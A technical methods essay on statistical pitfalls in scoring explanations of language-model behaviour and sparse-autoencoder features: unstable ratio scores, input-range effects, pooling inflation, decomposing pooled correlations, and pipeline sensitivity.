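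When five simulators predict the same answer, their predictions are not five independent items, so the evaluator should keep them together when drawing items. To find out whether a result would hold for other simulators, the evaluator has to draw simulators too. Five simulators give only 126 different combinations, so the resulting interval will be rough.

#### Where the bootstrap fails

Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* why resampling cannot fix a denominator close to zero. If the data are compatible with a denominator of zero, they are compatible with arbitrarily large ratios, so a valid confidence interval must be unbounded. The ordinary bootstrap always returns a finite interval, so its 95% interval may contain the true value far less than 95% of the time. If the null makes only three errors in 200 items, about 5% of the bootstrap samples will contain none of those errors, and the score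 will be undefined in those samples.

Very small tests can instead produce intervals that are too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) computed intervals for models on a mathematics test with 15 questions and found that some bootstrap intervals had zero width. A skill score's bootstrap interval would also have zero width if an explanation changed none of the simulator's predictions, because every resample would give a score of exactly zero, however few items there were.

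Fieller's method, which Franz recommends, gives a confidence interval for the score without dividing the numerator by the denominator. For any candidate score s, we compute each item's contribution to the numerator minus s times its contribution to the denominator, then average over the items. The interval contains every s for which this average is within about two standard errors of zero. Two invented tests of 200 items illustrate the intervals this produces.

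| | Null accuracy 95% | Null accuracy 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Null's errors | 10 | 60 |
| Errors the explanation corrects | 5 | 15 |
| New errors it causes | 3 | 3 |
| Skill score | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 95% interval (Fieller) | −0.63 to 0.67 | 0.07 to 0.32 |

The two tests give identical scores, but only the second is evidence that the explanation helped. In the first test, the raw difference is easier to interpret than the score. Accuracy was 1 percentage point higher with the explanation, with an interval from −1.8 to 3.8. With fewer than four null errors in 200 items, Fieller's interval is unbounded, so only the raw difference can be reported. Fieller's method assumes roughly normal averages, so its limits are approximate when errors are this rare.

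Franz warns that if researchers drop the unstable cases by reporting a ratio only when its interval is finite, the reported intervals can have a much lower confidence level than stated.

### Reading negative scores and scores above one

A negative score is evidence of harm when its whole interval lies below zero, as it does for Gemma 3 12B on Moral Machines, and the denominator is well away from zero. When the denominator is tiny, a negative score may correctly indicate the direction of the effect but not its size.

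No predictor can truly beat the best attainable loss, so a score above 1 points to an error in the estimates. The estimated ceiling may be too low or come from different items. Chance can also produce such a score in a small test. The brain-imaging study found some corrected correlations above 1 and set a minimum ceiling of 0.3 in response. This minimum limits extreme scores but also changes legitimate ones. For example, a correlation of 0.2 against a true ceiling of 0.2 should score 1, but the minimum reduces it to 0.67.

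The score is most misleading when the evaluator overestimates the best loss so much that the denominator becomes negative. Suppose the null's loss is 0.04, the estimated best loss is 0.05 and the explanation's loss is 0.08. The formula gives (0.04 − 0.08) / (0.04 − 0.05) = 4, a high score for an explanation whose loss is twice the null's. Checking the sign of the denominator before dividing prevents this.

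## Comparing and averaging scores across features and models

Dividing by the null's loss makes scores for different behaviours easier to compare, because it removes differences in units and base rates. In the study of normalised simulatability gain (NSG), Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher than Qwen 3 4B after this division, although explanations had raised the simulators' accuracy by almost the same amount for both.

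A baseline-normalised score still depends on how much the behaviour varies over the test inputs. Anyone who combines several scores must also decide how much weight to give each behaviour.

### How the range of inputs changes a score

If a simulator's mean squared error (MSE) stays the same while the behaviour varies less, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) falls. For example, the simulator for behaviour A is off by exactly 0.1 on every prompt, so testing only some of the prompts changes the variance but leaves the MSE at 0.01.

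| Prompts tested | True values | Variance | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| All four | 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.01 | 0 |

The explanation, the simulator and the size of the errors are the same in every row. If one paper reported 0.94 for its model and another reported 0.75 for a different model, the whole difference could come from the choice of prompts.

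*Computing R2/The evils of R2*, a set of university notes, discusses this problem for comparisons between populations. In a regression with one input, R² depends on the input's effect (β), the variance of the input (x) and the variance of everything else that affects the outcome (u):

R² = β²·Var(x) / (β²·Var(x) + Var(u))

Suppose a feature's activation equals the number of tennis words in a passage plus random noise with a variance of 1, and the explanation describes this exactly. The explanation is equally correct for a set of passages where the number of tennis words has a variance of 4 and a set where it has a variance of 0.25, but the FVE is 4/5, or 0.80, on the first set and 0.25/1.25, or 0.20, on the second.

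Dividing each skill score by its ceiling makes the two scores in the tennis example equal. The remaining error there is random, so the ceilings are the same as the scores, 0.80 and 0.20, and the corrected skill is 1 on both sets of passages. The division doesn't change the scores for behaviour A, because the remaining error there comes from the simulator's predictions and the ceiling is 1 for every choice of prompts.

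Correlations also depend on the range of the data. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) examined programs that predict how people rate audio quality. When it split the ratings into two or four ranges, the correlations within a range differed markedly from those over the full data. In tests of features, evaluators set the range when they decide how many strongly activating passages to mix with random ones. This may partly explain why the simulator Jev scored lower on Chen's windows of ordinary web text than on the original snippets.

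Using the same inputs for two models prevents the evaluator's choice of inputs from favouring one of them. The variance of the models' behaviours can still differ, since one model may give the same answer to nearly all the inputs while the other's answers change with the input. Publishing the variance beside the score lets readers see when this has happened.

### Three averages of the same two behaviours

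An evaluator with explanations of A and B might want a single number for both. There are at least three ways to get one.

The simplest is the mean of the two scores:

(0.90 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.55

Another is to add up the errors and divide by the sum of the variances within each behaviour:

1 − (0.01 + 0.0004) / (0.10 + 0.0005) = 0.90

The last is a pooled score, which treats the eight values as one set with a single grand mean of 0.275. Their variance around that mean is 0.1009, and the MSE over all eight predictions is 0.0052:

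1 − 0.0052 / 0.1009 = 0.95

The pooled score is higher than the score of either behaviour alone because the behaviours' means, 0.5 and 0.05, are each 0.225 from the grand mean. This adds 0.225², or 0.0506, to the MSE of the grand-mean null, which raises the score of any simulator that gets the two levels roughly right. A null that predicts 0.5 on every A prompt and 0.05 on every B prompt has an MSE of 0.0503, so it scores 0.50 on the pooled scale. Scoring the explanations against that null instead of the grand mean brings the pooled score back down from 0.95 to 0.90.

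The averages respond differently to two changes to behaviour B. The first change replaces B's explanation with the poor one from the first section, which led the simulator to predict 0.10 for every prompt and had an FVE of −5. The second keeps B's original explanation but writes B's probabilities as percentages and leaves A's as fractions.

| Average | Original | Poor explanation of B | B in percentages |
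|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two FVEs | 0.55 | −2.05 | 0.55 |
| Total error over total variance within behaviours | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Pooled, with one grand mean | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

The mean of the FVEs measures how well the explanation of a typical behaviour does. Each behaviour counts equally, and units don't matter. But FVE has no lower limit, so one behaviour that hardly varies can pull the mean far below zero. The median is safer when there are many behaviours.

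The score based on total error over total variance measures how much of the variation within these behaviours the explanations account for. It is an average of the FVEs weighted by variance, so A gets 99.5% of the weight. This weighting makes sense when all the behaviours have the same units and a large change matters more than a small one, but not for features whose activations are on unrelated scales, as the last column shows.

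The pooled score measures how well a reader can predict any of these values when they start without knowing even which behaviour tends to have higher values. That is a reasonable measure for a newcomer to the model, but the wrong one for an evaluator who wants to know whether the explanations distinguish between inputs, because a list of averages could earn half the available score.

All three can hide a failure. The Joint Working Group's guide to forecast verification, hosted by Australia's CAWCR, warns that pooling samples can mask variations, and averages in general can do the same. For example, Gemma 3 12B's high average NSG did not show that its explanations misled simulators on Moral Machines. The separate scores should therefore appear beside any average.

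### False skill from pooling

Meteorologists found the same inflation in scores that combine places with different climates. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagined a planet with two small islands where the weather is completely unpredictable. The best possible forecast uses only each island's long-run record, so it should have no skill.

They simulated 40,000 days of maximum temperatures, with an average above zero on one island and equally far below zero on the other. Each day, they forecast the probability that the temperature would exceed zero, using 100 random draws from that island's own climate. The pooled Brier skill score was zero when the two climates were identical, as it should be, but rose steadily as the averages moved apart.

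If the averages are one standard deviation above and below zero, the temperature exceeds zero on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. The pooled null predicts 50% on both islands and has a Brier score of 0.25. A forecast of each island's own frequency has a Brier score of 0.84 × 0.16, or 0.134. Its skill is therefore about 0.46, even though it gives the same probability for every day on a given island.

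Pooling features has the same effect if some activate far more often than others, so a simulator that knows only which features are common will score above zero. Pooling also makes good and poor predictions harder to tell apart. Hamill and Juras found that when the islands' climates were very different, every forecast looked nearly perfect, whatever its quality. In the running example, replacing B's explanation with one that is worse than useless lowers the pooled score only from 0.95 to 0.94.

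Their three formulas for the Brier skill score correspond to the three averages of A and B. Using a separate null for each island removes the false skill, whether the evaluator then sums the errors or averages the scores. A second experiment shows why the choice between summing and averaging still matters.

In this experiment, the event was a temperature above 2. Forecasts for island 1 were unrelated to its weather, while those for island 2 had a correlation of 0.9 with the weather there. The researchers then made island 2's temperatures more variable, which raised the event's frequency there from 3% to 26% of days. They computed several measures, including the equitable threat score, which Gilbert used on Finley's tornado forecasts.

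| Equitable threat score | Island 2 less variable | Island 2 more variable |
|---|---|---|
| Island 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Island 2 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Both islands pooled | 0.19 | 0.50 |

The pooled score more than doubled, although the forecasts for island 1 were still worthless and those for island 2 had improved only a little. Over 98% of the successful warnings now came from island 2. For the Brier skill score, Hamill and Juras note that if the evaluator adds up the errors, the more variable island still dominates the sum, even with a separate null for each island. Averaging the islands' separate scores avoids this problem.

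The problem also occurs with real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day, across the contiguous United States. The equitable threat score was 0.415 when they pooled all the locations, but about 0.28 when they sorted the locations into six groups by how often such rain fell and averaged the groups' scores.

Forecasters have good reason to pool, since scores for small groups are noisy and a few extreme scores can distort their average. Scoring groups separately also requires a long-run frequency for each one, preferably from separate data. One alternative in the paper is to redefine the event so that it is equally common everywhere, for example as a temperature above the local median. An evaluator of features could similarly ask simulators to predict whether an activation is in the top 1% for that feature.

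Hamill and Juras also recommend running the null through the whole calculation to check that it scores zero. The pooled score for A and B fails this test, because the null, which predicts each behaviour's mean, gets 0.50.

### Splitting a pooled correlation

Simulation scores for a single feature can be inflated in the same way. OpenAI's score combines the tokens of all the test sequences in one correlation, so a simulator can earn it by picking out the right tokens within a sequence or by recognising which sequences activate the neuron. Chen separates these contributions with a formula based on known results:

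r = r_w·√(1 − η²)·√(1 − η̂²) + r_b·η·η̂

- r_w is the correlation between true and predicted activations after subtracting each sequence's mean from its tokens.
- r_b is the correlation between the true and predicted means of the sequences, with longer sequences counting more.
- η² is the share of the variance in true activations that lies between sequences, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

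The formula can be proved by splitting each activation into its sequence's mean and a deviation from that mean. The deviations sum to zero within each sequence, so they have no covariance with anything constant within sequences. The total covariance is therefore the covariance of the deviations plus the covariance of the means. Dividing both terms by the product of the two overall standard deviations gives the formula.

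Treating A and B as two sequences of four tokens gives a pooled correlation of 0.974. The within-sequence part is 0.459 and the between-sequence part is 0.515, so more than half of the correlation comes from getting the two sequences' average levels right.

The between-sequence part cannot exceed η. A simulator that predicts one value for a whole sequence therefore scores at most η, and it reaches η if it predicts each sequence's true mean. On the 400 GPT-2 neurons that Chen sampled from OpenAI's release, η averaged 0.288.

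Chen used these neurons to compare Jev with GPT-4, whose predictions OpenAI had published. Both simulators worked from GPT-4's explanations. Jev's average pooled correlation was 0.197, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4, and Jev scored higher on 256 of the 400 neurons. Shuffling the explanations lowered Jev's score to 0.017, so its predictions depended on them.

Of the 0.037 gap, 0.027 lies between sequences and 0.010 within them. Jev's advantage came mostly from judging which sequences activate a neuron, and much less from finding the tokens responsible.

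| Average over 400 neurons | Jev | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled correlation | 0.197 | 0.160 |
| Correlation within sequences (r_w) | 0.165 | 0.143 |
| Correlation of sequence means (r_b) | 0.322 | 0.270 |
| Spread of predictions between sequences (η̂) | 0.393 | 0.296 |
| Rank correlation | 0.074 | 0.083 |

Jev is still slightly ahead within sequences, where it did better on 242 neurons. GPT-4 is slightly ahead in rank correlation, which uses only the order of the activations, though the difference could be due to chance. That lead was statistically significant when Jev used a scale with four levels instead of ten. Chen chose the split after seeing the data, so it explains the planned comparison but isn't an independent test.

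Jev was also given whole sequences, while GPT-4 was given only the text up to each token. This probably explains little of the gap, because when Chen limited Jev to the text up to each token on 100 neurons, its score fell from 0.185 to 0.182. Jev may also have been trained on OpenAI's data, which have been public since 2023, and that concern is harder to settle.

Both simulators scored below the 0.288 available from the sequence means alone, so a pooled score on this benchmark cannot show that a simulator finds the right tokens. On windows of ordinary web text, however, most of Jev's score (0.285 of 0.331) came from within sequences. Chen recommends reporting the within-sequence part beside the pooled score, which would let readers compare simulators on the skill they care about.

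### How much scores depend on the pipeline

Even a well-chosen average can change when researchers repeat the evaluation with different settings. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, published in July 2026, measured how much automated scores depend on such settings. It used sparse autoencoders for a small language model, Pythia-160M, and a larger one, Apertus-8B, with roughly 250 active features per experiment as the target. The researchers varied five things:

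- the corpus that supplied the test passages (general web text from the Pile or C4, Wikipedia, or computer code)
- the random draw of activating passages, repeated five times
- the explainer, which was either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording of the explanation, with three paraphrases of each original
- the architecture of the autoencoder, with three types

The scoring methods included simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity measures whether the passages that activate a feature most strongly are the ones that fit its explanation. The table gives the percentage of the score variance due to each source.

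| Model and measure | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
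| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Architecture accounts for at most 3% of the variance in seven of the eight rows and for 15% in the other. Corpus and draw together account for most of the variance except in fuzzing on Apertus, where rewording the explanation accounts for more than all the other factors combined. A paraphrase has the same meaning, so a score that changes this much with wording is a poor measure of an explanation's content.

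These shares are approximate. They come from the study's full table, and some differ from the percentages in its main text. For example, the share of variance in Pythia's simulation scores due to the draw is 50% in the table but 59% in the text. The five shares add up to about 100%, so they appear to leave out lasting differences between features. The study also used one simulator and one layer per model, and three architectures are too few for a precise estimate of how much architecture matters in general.

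Some of the variation in scores between datasets reflects real differences in the text. A feature that responds to legal language, for example, may deserve a different score on computer code. Differences in text are a less convincing explanation for the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text. Yet the ten highest-scoring features on the Pile overlapped with the ten highest on C4 less than expected by chance.

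A change in score may have little to do with the explanation. For one feature, five draws of passages led to five almost identical explanations, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time. Similar explanations therefore can't be assumed to have similar scores.

The mean simulation score over features also varied across Pythia's five draws, with values of 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. With 239 features, independent random draws should give averages within a few hundredths of each other, so something common to all the features in a draw probably changed as well. Mean detection scores varied much less, between 0.61 and 0.63.

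### What a comparison between models needs

These results are most damaging to comparisons between published scores. If one paper tests an autoencoder on Wikipedia and another tests a different autoencoder on web text, the difference in corpus alone could explain the difference in scores. Normalising does not help, because the correlations and other measures in the study were already unitless.

An evaluator comparing two autoencoders within one experiment can avoid much of the problem by using the same corpus, explainer and simulator for both. Any effect of these choices that is equal for both then cancels. Effects of the draw do not cancel completely, because the two autoencoders have different features and each feature has its own activating passages. The evaluator therefore needs several draws for each autoencoder and can trust a difference between autoencoders only if it is clearly larger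 than the differences between draws. By this standard, a gap of 0.01 in mean detection score would mean little on Pythia.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compared architectures with the other settings held fixed. The largest difference on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations, between the simulation scores of two types of autoencoder. The same two types differed by 0.10 standard deviations on purity and by almost nothing on fuzzing, so papers that each used only one of these measures could reach different conclusions.

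The study proposes a stability check for evaluations of this kind. The researcher repeats the evaluation while changing one setting, preferably the draw because it is the cheapest, and calculates two numbers:

- The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. The study asks for at least 0.5.
- The lift is the overlap between the highest-scoring features in two runs, divided by the overlap expected by chance. The study asks for at least 2.

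Simulation fails the first test when the draw changes, with intraclass correlations just below zero on both models. It passes when only the wording changes, with correlations of 0.86 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus. Passing shows that a score is repeatable, which a fair comparison requires, but not that the score measures the explanation well.

The evaluator should also check that every average score covers the same features, because the average can change when different features qualify. On Pythia, 258 of the sampled features activated at least once on the Pile, but only 215 did on Wikipedia. Requiring ten activating passages would have left 143 features on the Pile and 131 on Wikipedia.

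Chen had Jev score 105 explanations of 49 features on both the original snippets and the web text. The same explanation scored best on both for 36 features. The two sets disagreed about as often as two halves of the same set did, so ten passages per feature were also too few to tell which explanation of a feature was better.

### When to report the raw loss as well

Predictions can have a high skill score and still be too inaccurate for their intended use, which is why *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) advises reading R² together with measures of error size. Suppose someone needs to know a model's probability of answering "yes" to within 0.05. The predictions for behaviour A miss by 0.1 every time, so they are all unusable despite an FVE of 0.90. Those for behaviour B miss by 0.02 every time, so they are all good enough despite an FVE of 0.20. Always predicting B's mean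 would also be good enough, so raw loss is useful alongside the skill score but cannot replace it.

Raw loss is also more informative when the behaviour hardly varies. Changing B's prediction on the second prompt from 0.06 to 0.04 raises B's FVE from 0.20 to 0.40, while a change of 0.02 in one of A's predictions moves A's FVE by only about 0.01. A reader who saw only the FVEs would think B's explanation had improved a great deal, even though just one prediction had moved by two percentage points.

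A different difficulty arises when single outcomes are nearly random but their totals are not. *This well-known paradox of R-squared is still buggin me* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, considers two states where the probability that a voter supports a given party is 0.45 and 0.55. These probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.5 for the votes. Knowing a voter's state therefore explains 0.05²/0.5², or 1%, of the variance in votes, even though a shift from 45% to 55% decides an election.

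The post suggests that the variance of single votes may be the wrong denominator, since people usually care about totals, but its author is not fully satisfied with that answer. The same problem arises with language models. If a model answers "yes" to 45% of questions on one topic and 55% on another, an explanation that reports these rates has a Brier skill score of only 0.01 when the best loss is set to zero. Yet over 10,000 questions on each topic, the explanation correctly predicts a difference of 1,000 "yes" answers.

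A score of 0.01 is easier to interpret alongside the ceiling. If nothing else about a question affects the answer, the ceiling is also 0.01 and the explanation is complete. If other details matter, the ceiling is higher and the explanation has missed them. An evaluator interested in totals can avoid the issue by defining the behaviour as the rate on each topic and scoring predictions of that rate.

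### A reporting line

The essential figures for an explanation fit on one line. For behaviour B, it would read:

For behaviour B, the MSE is 0.0004, compared with 0.0005 for a null that always predicts the mean of the test values (0.05). This gives a skill score of 0.20, with a ceiling of 1. The score is based on four prompts and one simulator, and no 95% interval is available. The strongest score without an explanation is provisionally 0.80, from topic means.

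The last figure relies on the earlier assumption that prompts 1 and 2 concern one topic and prompts 3 and 4 another. Predicting each topic's mean then gives an MSE of 0.0001 and a skill of 0.80 against the overall mean, compared with 0.20 for the explanation.

An evaluator would need more data to complete the line:

- **Null:** The overall mean and the topic means come from the test values themselves. Both should come from separate items.
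- **Ceiling:** It is 1 only because the example supplies the exact probabilities. With one sampled answer per prompt, the ceiling under the Brier score would be 0.011, and estimating it would take repeated runs.
- **Interval:** Four prompts are too few for a meaningful one.
- **Explanation-free score:** The prompts are invented, so there is no record of how anyone selected or ordered them. A real test might contain cues that allow a rule to score above 0.80.
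- **Stability:** The example has one set of prompts and one wording of the explanation. It cannot show how much the 0.20 would change with another set or a paraphrase.
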